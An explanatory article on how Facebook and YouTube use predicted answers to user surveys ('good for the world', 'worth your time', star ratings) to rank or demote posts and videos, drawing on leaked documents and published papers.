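# Predicting whether users would call a post good for the world: survey-trained quality models in social media feeds

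## How feeds rank posts, and why platforms ask users questions

A social media feed is a list of posts that software picks and orders for one user at one moment. On most large platforms, the order depends mainly on how likely the user is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each post. Over the past decade, several companies have also begun asking a small sample of users a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time or whether it is good for the world. They train a model on the answers to estimate how everyone else would have answered, and move posts up or down the feed depending on how favourable the estimates are.

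### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides a feed's work into four stages. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. It then gathers candidates from the remaining posts, using little computation per item because the pool can contain billions of items. At YouTube, this step leaves hundreds or thousands of videos, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Next, the platform ranks the candidates by scoring the value of showing each one to this user now. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance to keep one source from filling the screen.

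Survey answers matter mostly at the ranking stage. Meta's page *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the process for short videos. A lightweight model narrows the pool to roughly 10 to 100 reels. Other models then predict how long the user will watch each one, and how likely the user is to like it, finish it, hide it or ask for less of the same. Much of the information behind these predictions is past engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) names two predictors that often matter most: how often this user has engaged with similar posts, and how often other users have engaged with this one.

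The platform still has to turn many predictions into one order, and for that it uses a value formula. X has published the code of its "For You" feed, in which a model predicts the probability of fifteen different actions. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report then scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05. Without the chance of a report, the score would be 0.15, three times as high. The company chooses the weights, and it can add a predicted survey answer to the formula as another term.

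### The vocabulary

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of the main measures that platforms use. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop in 2023, where 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform, tried to agree on what the industry knows. It is an unusually good source on platforms' private practice, but the participants spoke off the record, so many findings take the form "several platforms reported", with no company or number attached. For each proposition, the paper lists the available public evidence, much of it from internal Facebook documents that leaked in 2021.

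| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Actions users take on a post | Commenting on a photo |
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | The number of people active on a given day |
| Session | One occasion on which a user opens the app | Ten minutes of scrolling on a bus |
| Quality score | A score attached to a post itself, the same for every viewer, where higher is meant to be better | A classifier's rating of how informative an article is |
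| Item-level survey | A question about one particular post or video | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A question about a person's overall experience or attitudes | "Rate your YouTube experience today" |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what the feed will show | "See less like this" |

An answer to an item-level survey applies to one user and one post. Two people can disagree about whether the same video was worth their time and both be right. If a platform averages many users' answers about a post, it gets a quality score for the post itself.

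### Four things "optimise" can mean

People often say that a platform "optimises for engagement". Cunningham and colleagues point out that the phrase can refer to goals at four different levels of a company.

The highest-level metric is the company goal, typically daily active users or revenue. Below that, a team may have a goal for the next six to twelve months, and the company measures progress by withholding the team's new features from a group of users (the holdout) and comparing them with everybody else. At the next level, the company decides whether a single change goes live by running an experiment of a week or two, called the launch test. The lowest-level metric is the term in the value formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

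A feed's value formula can reward one thing while the company uses it to pursue another. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how users would answer a question about whether a video matches their interests. The prediction goes into the value formula, but the results Meta reports for the model include gains in retention and total engagement. The formula therefore optimises partly for what users would say interests them, but that is little evidence of the goal Meta uses it to pursue.

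According to Cunningham, executives care about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. But teams often receive targets for short-term engagement because it is easier to measure.

### Where engagement misleads

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feed also uses many other factors, but several platforms at the workshop described long-running experiments with the same result. People who return to a product for years presumably get some value from it.

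Some posts draw many actions but are poor in most other respects. Tas and Chiraphadhanakul explain in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* that a viral hoax on Facebook could collect many comments and reshares, which the ranking system would normally treat as signs of interest, even though users told the company they did not want to see it. A leaked 2019 analysis found a similar problem on a larger scale. Administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy material that had already drawn high engagement.

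Clicks were a poor measure of whether YouTube viewers found what they wanted. In the company's example, a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on one promising title after another and keeps finding fans talking in their bedrooms. Each click counted as a success. YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But watch time was also misleading, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret.

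Cunningham's explanation is that engagement records a first reaction, so it works well for jokes and pictures, which people can judge immediately, but badly for factual claims, which they can't. Similarly, apples sold on looks alone would look delicious but have little flavor. Publishers make this worse because honest ones pick the most clickable true headline, while dishonest ones pick from all possible headlines. The most clickable headlines will therefore be false more often than average. Readers learn to discount them, but never fully, because an intriguing headline is sometimes true.

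An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Another from 2020 found that posts with very high reach did worse than average on the "good for the world" question. Correlations like these can arise from the ranking itself. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated across all available posts, and the ranking formula penalises low quality. A low-quality post then reaches users only if it is exceptionally engaging, so among the posts users see, the more engaging ones will be worse on average. Cunningham notes that it is unclear from the 2019 document whether the analyst studied all available posts or only those that users saw.

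Some evidence points the other way. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ranked feed in that comparison already included quality scores, so the result does not show that ranking by engagement alone would do better than a chronological feed. YouTube denies that "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones. That may well be true, but an average over all videos is weak evidence about the few that rank highest.

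An experiment at Facebook avoids the problem of correlations. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula; removing the terms that penalised clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the biggest effect. These users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after a month but were less active after two years, so a two-week launch test would have made the feed with fewer quality terms look better.

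More recent work compares feeds with what users say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study in which 715 X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic human values. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds based on young adults' stated preferences had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. If stated preferences and engagement were unrelated, the overlap would have been about the same as for a random order, so the two conflicted in this study.

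### What a question adds

Clicks and likes are ambiguous. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a platform cannot know from a click how the person experienced the post afterwards, and that one remedy is to ask. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the ceremony, the singer or the dress. Ravi Iyer, another co-author and a former Meta employee, said in the same interview that surveys bring out what people "want to want", such as more informative posts, when their clicks indicate something else. Survey answers are not necessarily truer than clicks, because people may give the answer they would like to be true of themselves.

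Surveys also differ from buttons in who supplies the data. A small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments on a platform. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) shows in a model that if people with more extreme views engage more actively, a ranking that rewards engagement will rank extreme posts higher for everybody. Data from "hide" and "see less" buttons also comes from a small minority of users. At most platforms in the workshop, only a single-digit percentage of users used any control other than following, and a 2022 Facebook analysis found about 0.5% as many negative reactions as positive ones.

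Groups of users also abuse buttons by reporting or blocking posts to reduce their reach. With a survey, the platform randomly chooses whom to ask and about which post, so an organised group cannot choose which posts to rate. However, people can still ignore the question, and those who answer may differ from those who do not.

Platforms also like surveys because they let a company demote a post and attribute the judgment to its users. Companies do not like to be seen judging content themselves. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgment to pick "trending" topics, the company shut down many projects that relied on it. In 2020, according to Cunningham, News Feed engineers were told to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of user preferences.

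### From story surveys to predicted answers

In 2015, Facebook was already surveying tens of thousands of people a day. Its "story surveys" showed users two posts and asked which they would rather see, and the company compared their choices with its own ranking. If a significant number of people preferred other posts to a viral one, the viral post could appear lower in everyone's feed. A viral post has so many viewers that Facebook could ask some of them directly, without modeling individual taste.

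To extend the method to ordinary posts, platforms had to predict users' answers. In May 2019, Facebook announced that it had asked people which posts were worth their time and would now show them links that it predicted they would find worthwhile (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). The company added photos and videos that August, and in July 2020 it began using surveys, together with hides and reports, to predict what people would rather not see. YouTube built a measure of "valued" watch time from star ratings. By the 2023 workshop, five of the seven platforms present were using item-level surveys, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers.

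In recent work on Reels, Meta checked its earlier rules for guessing users' interests against survey responses. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users confirmed fewer than half of the videos marked as a true interest.

But survey answers are scarce. Meta collects thousands a day on a service where a single experiment can involve more than 10 million users, and calls the data "extremely sparse". A new post may have no answers at all when the platform has to rank it, and most users have never rated anything like it. YouTube trains a model on the responses it gets and uses it to predict everyone else's, holding back some real answers to check the predictions. Technically this is much like predicting a click, except that a platform eventually sees whether the user clicked. For nearly every view in a feed, the platform never asks the survey question, so the value formula has only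 a predicted answer.

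## Facebook's "good for the world" survey and what the company did with it

In 2020, Facebook asked users about posts in their feeds: "Is this kind of post good for the world?" It trained a model on the answers, tried two ways of demoting the posts the model flagged, and approved the milder one.

This is the best documented case of a platform demoting posts because of predicted survey answers, mainly because outsiders saw internal documents. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), reporters at The New York Times, reviewed a summary of the experiments for *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. A year later Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, shared more than 1,300 internal documents, which reached Congress and hundreds of journalists. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes the ones that Gizmodo has published,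 including "How Much of News Feed is Good (or Bad) For The World?" Cunningham and colleagues quote from several others.

### A question written for demotion

In April 2018, Facebook had already asked people who logged in whether Facebook itself was good for the world, as the Associated Press reported in *Facebook asks users if they think it's 'good for the world'* (2018). The poll appeared under the heading "We'd like to do better", with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It measured how users felt about the company, so executives couldn't use it to decide which posts to rank higher or lower. The 2020 survey asked about individual posts, so a model could be trained on the answers.

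According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the question was "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". Facebook therefore ran the survey from the start to collect examples of posts to push down. This is also why the team went on to predict "bad for the world" answers rather than "good" ones. A model of that kind leaves posts that most people consider harmless where they are and doesn't promote posts that many people admire.

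The documents establish the purpose of the question, but how Facebook chose the wording is less certain because that account comes from former staff. Cunningham writes that platforms try several wordings and keep one whose answers match their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, and he gives "is this good for the world?" as an example of the awkward phrasing that results. The workshop paper attributes a similar claim about Facebook to "former Facebook employees", but it cites only Cunningham's essay, and Cunningham is also its first author, so both sources rest on one insider's account. The account is plausible because a question meant to support demotion is only useful if it identifies posts the company would like to demote.

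### The most widely seen posts did worse

Facebook's analysts compared the answers with each post's reach, the number of people who saw it. They found that among posts with very high reach, "especially the top 1-2 percentile", "good for the world" answers were less common than average and "bad for the world" answers were more common. Some employees told Roose and colleagues that the finding alarmed them.

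The posts with the most reach did worst in the company's own survey, which was also awkward for its public position. Meta's *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020), published that November, argued that lists of the pages with the most engagement give a poor picture of what people see. "Engagement does not predict reach," the company wrote, and it published lists of the publishers and pages with the most reach instead. Reach probably is the better guide to what people see. The two findings are compatible, because the public lists ranked American publishers and pages over one week, while the internal analysis was about single posts.

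There are at least two possible explanations for the pattern. The ranking system may spread posts that provoke comments and reshares, which are often the posts people think badly of. Or posts with high reach may differ in subject, since a post that reaches millions is more likely to be about news or politics, while a friend's holiday photo, which hardly anyone would call bad for the world, reaches a few dozen people. Posts with high reach would then be rated worse than average even if the ranking system didn't favor bad posts. The sentence that Cunningham and colleagues quote compares posts with very high reach to the average, so readers can't use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

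The cause matters less to someone deciding where to intervene. One post that a million people see gets as many views as 10,000 posts that a hundred people each see. A model that demotes a few very popular posts can therefore change a lot of what users see and how often they come back.

### Two experiments in demotion

The team named its experiments "P(Bad for the World)", meaning the probability that someone shown a given post would call it bad for the world. Roddy Lindsay, the head of a health technology company, explained the notation that week in an opinion piece for The Information, *Facebook Has a Recipe For Better Social Media*.

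In the first experiment, Facebook strongly demoted posts with unfavourable predictions. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often, and executives watch the number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, adding that this was why it tried a different approach.

In the second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook eventually approved it.

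An invented example shows why the strength of a demotion matters so much. Suppose four posts have ranking scores of 10, 9, 7 and 4, and the model flags the first one. If Facebook halves its score to 5, the post falls to third place. If Facebook takes off only 15%, the score becomes 8.5 and the post falls to second. With a 15% cut, a post can only fall below posts that the value formula scored at least 85% as high. This is probably part of the reason the second version did not reduce sessions, and also why it removed less.

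Critics took the episode as proof that Facebook put growth first. Lindsay argued that training algorithms on surveys had enormous promise if the company would accept a short-term loss. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that no News Feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and added that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over decisions. His statement about time spent is compatible with the team's summary, which is about sessions, and a drop in sessions can lead the company to reject a proposal without being the only consideration. As far as the published evidence shows, the team changed its approach because sessions dropped, which is the reason the team itself gave.

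Roose and colleagues give no numbers for either experiment, so it is harder to judge whether the second version was a bad compromise. Suppose the strong version cut views of objectionable posts by 20%. If the mild version cut them by 18%, the team kept nearly all of the benefit without losing sessions, and any company would have made the same choice. If the mild version cut them by only 2%, Facebook gave up nearly all of the benefit to protect sessions. Both possibilities are consistent with the Times's account, and Facebook never mentions the experiments in its public posts about survey ranking.

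The model's accuracy is also missing, which affects how to interpret the lost sessions. If the model was inaccurate, it would have demoted many posts that nobody minded, and people might have opened the app less because their feeds had become duller. If it was accurate, the same loss would suggest that people come back partly for posts that they themselves call bad for the world. A better model might recover sessions in the first case but lose even more in the second.

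Roose and colleagues also don't report how long the experiments ran, beyond calling them "early tests". Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms had shown that an effect on activity can change direction between the first month and the second year, so a loss of sessions in a short test might later have shrunk, reversed or grown. "Objectionable" could refer to further survey answers, to ratings by other classifiers, or to the model's own predictions. In the last case, a fall would be almost automatic, because demoting posts with high predictions reduces their views.

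### What else was on the table

Facebook ran the experiments while it was considering several ways to deal with misinformation. Days after the November 2020 election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score the company assigned to publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. Publishers such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive who ran the integrity division, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

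Two other proposals made less progress than the demotion model. One, "correct the record", would have notified users who had interacted with false news. According to two people with knowledge of the discussions, policy executives vetoed it because the notifications would have gone disproportionately to people who shared false stories from right-wing websites. The other was an algorithm to demote "hate bait", posts that follow the rules but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it only in groups, reportedly after the policy team determined that a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed both accounts, saying that the first tool had worked less well than the company hoped and that the second could have punished publishers for their followers' comments or let hostile users get a page demoted by spamming it.

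The survey model may have succeeded simply because the approved version caused no measured drop in sessions or time spent. Another possible reason is that Facebook could present its demotions as the judgment of its users. That would fit the instruction to News Feed engineers that year to speak only of user preferences, but nobody whom Roose and colleagues quote gives it as the reason.

### The "worth your time" test on political posts

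Facebook also tested survey predictions on political posts, which it called "civic" content. For 15 days in 2020, it included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking these posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to a leaked document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The Gizmodo index includes a paper called "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which its writers labelled as a launch. If this is the same project, Facebook took it beyond the test, and the title suggests that the model based its predictions largely on engagement.

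In Cunningham's experience, answers to most such questions follow engagement closely and often conflict with objective measures of quality. For example, people frequently rate misinformation as "worth my time". If this is right, it is surprising that showing people more of what they are predicted to find worthwhile reduced misinformation.

The effect probably depends on which signals lost influence when the survey term was added. A value formula that relies heavily on predicted comments and reshares tends to rank political misinformation highly, because misinformation attracts both. Adding any term that favours it less reduces the influence of comments and reshares on the final order. "Worth your time" answers may therefore be a mediocre guide to the truth and still be a better one than predicted comments and reshares. To measure how much the answers themselves contributed, Facebook would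 have had to compare this feed with one that gave comments and reshares less weight and had no survey term. Cunningham and colleagues cite no such comparison.

Some of the 12% could also come from a general fall in views of political posts, which would have reduced views of accurate news as well as misinformation. And 15 days is too short to learn much about retention. Still, this result is more informative than one measured with the survey itself, because it measures an outcome the survey question did not mention.

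### What Facebook announced afterwards

In April 2021, five months after the Times article, Facebook announced that it would use surveys more. Gupta (2021), a product director at the company, listed the plans in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Facebook would build on its "worth your time" surveys and ask people around the world which posts they found inspirational, aiming to rank such posts higher. It would ask whether they wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking, sports or politics. It would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. The button for hiding a post would become more prominent. Facebook would continue to use engagement as one of many signals.

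Gupta does not mention "good for the world". The questions in the announcement are all about what respondents want for themselves, not how a post affects other people. One question still came close to the old purpose. Gupta wrote that people were complaining about too much politics and about other posts and comments that spoiled their experience, and called this "a sensitive area" that the company would have to study first.

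The policy changed most for political content. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) set out the approach in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post the company kept updating for four years. Facebook began reducing the amount of political content in people's feeds in 2021, citing user feedback. That year it also stopped ranking political posts higher when it predicted that someone would comment on or share them, according to an internal statement the Wall Street Journal published in 2023. In an April 2023 update, the company said it was continuing to move away from engagement and towards signals based on user surveys for political content, but it did not say which questions it was asking.

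The idea behind the 15-day test, using survey answers to rank political posts, became official policy within three years. No published document connects the test to the policy, and outside researchers cannot isolate the surveys' effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines users' reactions to news posts over this period. It also checks whether publishers posted less and whether reactions to other kinds of posts changed, to rule out other causes of any decline. This method can show that Facebook reduced the visibility of news, but not which signal it used to do so.

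*A Pretty Blunt Approach*, a study of Italian politicians, covers about 2.5 million posts from 901 Facebook accounts between January 2021 and November 2025. It found that Meta's policy of reducing the visibility of political posts affected mainstream and extremist accounts differently, and that accounts could make up for lost visibility by posting more, which undermined the policy's intent. It also found gaps between the observed effects and what Meta disclosed under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Reducing the visibility of political posts in general is much cruder than using a model that tries to pick out the particular posts people object to.

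Meta reversed course in January 2025. As part of an overhaul of its moderation policies, it said it would phase political content back in to meet demand, with a "more personalized approach" (Xinhua, *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads*, 2025). Users who want less politics can turn it down in their settings. By September 2025, Meta said in *Our Approach to Political Content* that, after testing various approaches, it would begin to treat political posts more like any others. It justified both the 2021 reduction and the 2025 return by appealing to what users wanted. Preferences may have changed in four years, or differed between users all along, but an appeal to feedback is hard to check when the company does not publish the questions and answers.

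### Whether Facebook still uses the question

Meta has not said in its main public pages on ranking whether it still predicts "bad for the world" answers. The closest it has come to publishing an official list of demotions was in September 2021, when it first revealed 28 categories of posts that it demotes. Tobitt (2021) reported in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* that one category was based on a survey in which Facebook asked users whether they trusted news publishers, and that it demoted those that were "broadly untrusted". Neowin's *Here is the type of content Facebook demotes on its platform* lists the categories that the company attributed to direct feedback from users. They include clickbait, pages full of advertisements, and comments that people are likely to report or hide, but nothing called "bad for the world".

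Meta has since shortened the list. According to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company stopped using the "broadly untrusted" signal in March 2023. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines, including those on ad-heavy pages and on posts with suspicious virality. It gave no reason for most of these removals, so it may have stopped the demotions or only stopped describing them.

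A survey model could also be missing from the list because its predictions were personalised. In *Types of Content We Demote*, Meta defines these demotions as ones that apply "for everyone". It says it handles some other posts through personalised ranking, which makes them less visible only to people who prefer not to see them. If Facebook predicted a separate "bad for the world" answer for each user and post, the demotion would count as personalised ranking.

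Meta's more detailed descriptions of its ranking system don't mention the question either. *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions for posts from friends, groups and pages that the user follows, including the chance that the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or follow a link out of Facebook. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists ten more for suggested posts, such as whether the user will share a post, screenshot it or click the "X" to hide it. None of the twenty is a predicted survey answer. The closest is the chance that a user will click "Show more" when Facebook offers the choice.

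The question's absence from these lists is only weak evidence that Meta has stopped using it. Meta describes the lists as "some of the significant predictions", and it has an obvious reason to leave out a model built to demote posts. When it first released such details, in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), it said that they covered the vast majority of signals in Feed ranking, but that it had to be careful with signals that could help people get around its defences against bad content. In *Reducing the distribution of problematic content*, updated in April 2025, Meta still says that it considers survey responses, along with likes, comments and shares, when it decides what kinds of posts to demote.

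Court cases have made more of the company's internal research public. Cunningham and colleagues cite documents from Massachusetts' 2023 case against Meta, but those documents deal with hidden like counts and notification settings rather than survey-based ranking. The survey model that Meta has described in most detail, the one for Reels, predicts whether a video matches the viewer's own interests.

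## YouTube's surveys: star ratings, valued watch time, and informative or misleading videos

YouTube's main survey, like Meta's survey for Reels, asks viewers about their own experience of a video, which they rate from one to five stars. For news and health, YouTube also relies on hired evaluators, because viewers can be satisfied with a video that misleads them.

### From clicks to valued watch time

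In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that they merely clicked on. It changed its suggested videos in March and, as The Next Web (2012) reported, its search results in October. YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. In tests of the new search ranking, YouTube found "less clicking, more watching", roughly as one would expect when a ranking rewards watch time instead of clicks.

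Cunningham and colleagues write that the change also increased retention in the long term. They cite a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, who reports the 20% drop in views but does not mention retention.

Watch time includes hours that people later regret. Goodrow's post describes how YouTube tries to separate these from time well spent:

1. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars.
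2. It asks those who give one or two stars why the rating was so low. It asks those who give four or five what was good about the video, for instance whether it was inspirational or meaningful.
3. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watch time" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars.
4. It trains a model on the ratings to predict the ratings of all other viewers. It keeps some real ratings out of the training data and compares them with the model's predictions.

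Suppose a viewer watches a 20-minute video and gives it three stars, then watches a 5-minute video and gives it five. The watch time is 25 minutes, but the valued watch time is 5, because only videos rated four or five stars count. A three-star rating therefore adds no more than a one-star rating. Long videos still have a large advantage, because a 40-minute video with four stars adds eight times as much valued watch time as a 5-minute video with five.

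For a view that nobody rated, YouTube has only the prediction. If the model gives a ten-minute view a 60% chance of four or five stars, the expected valued watch time is six minutes. YouTube has not published its exact calculation, so it may combine the numbers differently.

YouTube holds back some survey answers to test the model, because a model can fit its training data closely and still predict new answers badly. This test cannot show whether the model is right about people who never answer surveys, a problem Google researchers have also worked on.

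YouTube also uses ratings to interpret other signals. In Goodrow's example, some people share every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, so the system gives their shares little weight.

### The questions on record

YouTube does not appear to publish a list of its survey questions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from screenshots, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collected. Know Your Meme's *This Video Is*, a page about an internet joke, lists the answers viewers could tick in 2019. The Daily Dot's *YouTube's new prompt asking "does this feel like AI slop?" raises questions* (2026) describes a question that appeared that year.

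| Seen | Question or answers | Source | Has YouTube said that it affects ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | A scale from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding" | Cunningham and colleagues | Not for this scale |
| 2019 | One to five stars, then boxes for "life-changing", "useful", "informative", "inspiring", "calming", "enjoyable", "heartwarming" and "other" | Know Your Meme | Yes for the stars, not for the boxes |
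| 2023 | Problems on the homepage that day, such as too many "clickbait" videos or too few new topics | Cunningham and colleagues | No |
| March 2026 | "Does this feel like AI slop?" | The Daily Dot | No |

The 2018 scale has one negative answer and four positive ones. According to participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people rarely choose anything below four on an ordinary five-point scale, so a company needs more positive answers to tell good videos from excellent ones. The 2023 question is a user-level survey. An answer such as "too many videos from celebrities" applies to a whole homepage, so YouTube could not use it directly to rate any one video.

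Viewers could thus choose "informative" as an answer, but none of these sources shows YouTube asking whether a video was misleading. Cunningham and colleagues include "misleading" in a general list of qualities that platforms ask about, but don't link it to YouTube. The boxes from 2019 were reasons for liking a video. YouTube also asks people why they gave a low rating, and "misleading" may have been one of the possible answers, but the documented wordings don't include those answers.

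Even the answer "informative" is hard to interpret. Someone who believes a false video will probably consider it informative. Some people also ticked boxes as a joke. Know Your Meme traces the joke to September 2019, when someone posted an image of a silly video with five stars and every box ticked. Later examples included a clip of a dog eating a burrito in one second. Some of these images were edited, and nobody outside YouTube knows how many real answers were jokes. But a model trained on the boxes would have had some joke answers in its training data, such as "life-changing" for the burrito video.

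The March 2026 question differs in asking viewers to judge the video more than their own enjoyment of it. It asks about "AI slop", which commonly means low-quality videos made with AI. The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports that viewers answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". It also notes that people are poor at recognising AI-generated material and are getting worse as the tools improve. Notebookcheck records another version that asks about "low-quality AI". A viewer could reasonably answer "extremely" about a dull video made without AI. Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* points out that YouTube has not explained how it will use the answers.

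### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhao, Kumthekar and colleagues at Google (2019), is the first technical account of how YouTube predicts satisfaction separately from engagement. It covers the panel that suggests what to watch after the current video, where the ranking model makes several predictions about each of a few hundred candidates.

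Zhao and colleagues sort these predictions into two groups. The engagement group includes whether the user will click and how long they will watch. The satisfaction group includes whether the user will like or dismiss the video and what rating they will give. The system combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication", and engineers adjust the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

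An ordinary model of this kind passes all its information through one shared network before making the separate predictions. This can work badly when the tasks have little in common, because changes that improve the prediction of clicks may harm the prediction of ratings. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the shared network with several smaller ones, called experts, and gave each task its own mixture of them:

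mixture for a task = sum of (weight of the expert for that task × output of the expert)

The weights for each task add up to 1, and the model recalculates them for each user and video. Predicting likes can therefore draw mostly on one expert while predicting watch time draws on others. In practice, the satisfaction tasks tended to rely heavily on a few experts.

The researchers compared the designs in live experiments on YouTube. They measured engagement by the time users spent on recommended videos, and satisfaction by their survey ratings.

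| Design | Multiplications (millions) | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 3.7 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Larger shared network | 6.1 | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 | +0.45% | +3.07% |

More than half of the 3.07% gain may have come from using a bigger model, since the larger shared network alone gained 1.89%. All four designs predicted both engagement and satisfaction, so the experiment compared ways of making the predictions and did not measure how much YouTube gained by including satisfaction in the ranking. Still, engagement and satisfaction rose together, so a better model did not have to lower one to raise the other.

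Cunningham and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' paper as evidence that YouTube predicts survey responses and uses the predictions to rank videos. This is probably right, but Zhao and colleagues mention surveys only as a way to evaluate the live experiments, and do not explain where the ratings that their model predicts come from. The star survey is the most likely source, because the model treats a rating as a number and a like as a yes or no. Two years later, Goodrow removed most of the doubt by listing survey responses among the signals behind recommendations and describing the model that predicts them.

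Zhao and colleagues also explain that a platform can't rely on ratings alone because collecting enough of them to train a large ranking model would cost too much. Survey responses are still scarce in newer systems. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", but users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they are shown.

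Users can rate only videos they have chosen to watch, and they are more likely to choose those at the top of the list. Zhao and colleagues added a small separate network to estimate the effect of a video's position, so that the main model would not score a video higher just because it had been shown in a prominent place. This raised engagement by 0.24%, but they do not report its effect on satisfaction.

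Zhao and colleagues often found that a model's accuracy on stored data did not match its performance with live users. A model can therefore predict YouTube's held-back ratings well and still fail to improve what people see. Some of the same researchers later adapted the approach to short videos in Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Multitask Ranking System for Immersive Feed and No More Clicks*. Videos in such a feed play automatically one after another, so clicks, which had been a basic engagement signal, are no longer available.

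### Why YouTube hires evaluators for news and health

Goodrow wrote that clicks, watch time and surveys work well for music and entertainment, which is what most people come to YouTube to watch. They are less reliable for news and science, where a viewer may sincerely give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The rating only measures how the viewer felt about the video, and the viewer usually can't check the claim or learn from the video itself that it's false.

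Personalisation makes the problem worse. A model that predicts each person's rating will tend to recommend flat-earth videos to the few people who would rate them highly, who are also the people most likely to believe them. Goodrow also pointed out that, according to surveys, "borderline" videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers, which would be reassuring if YouTube showed everybody the same videos.

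YouTube therefore pays evaluators around the world to judge the quality of information in videos and channels, using public guidelines. To decide how authoritative a video is, they consider:

- whether it delivers what it promises
- what expertise the subject requires
- the reputation of the speaker and the channel
- the main topic, and whether the video is satire.

Evaluators also assess whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, whether it is intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines these judgments into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or contain harmful misinformation. For health topics, it also consults experts such as doctors. In the available documentation, evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, while viewers report whether it is informative.

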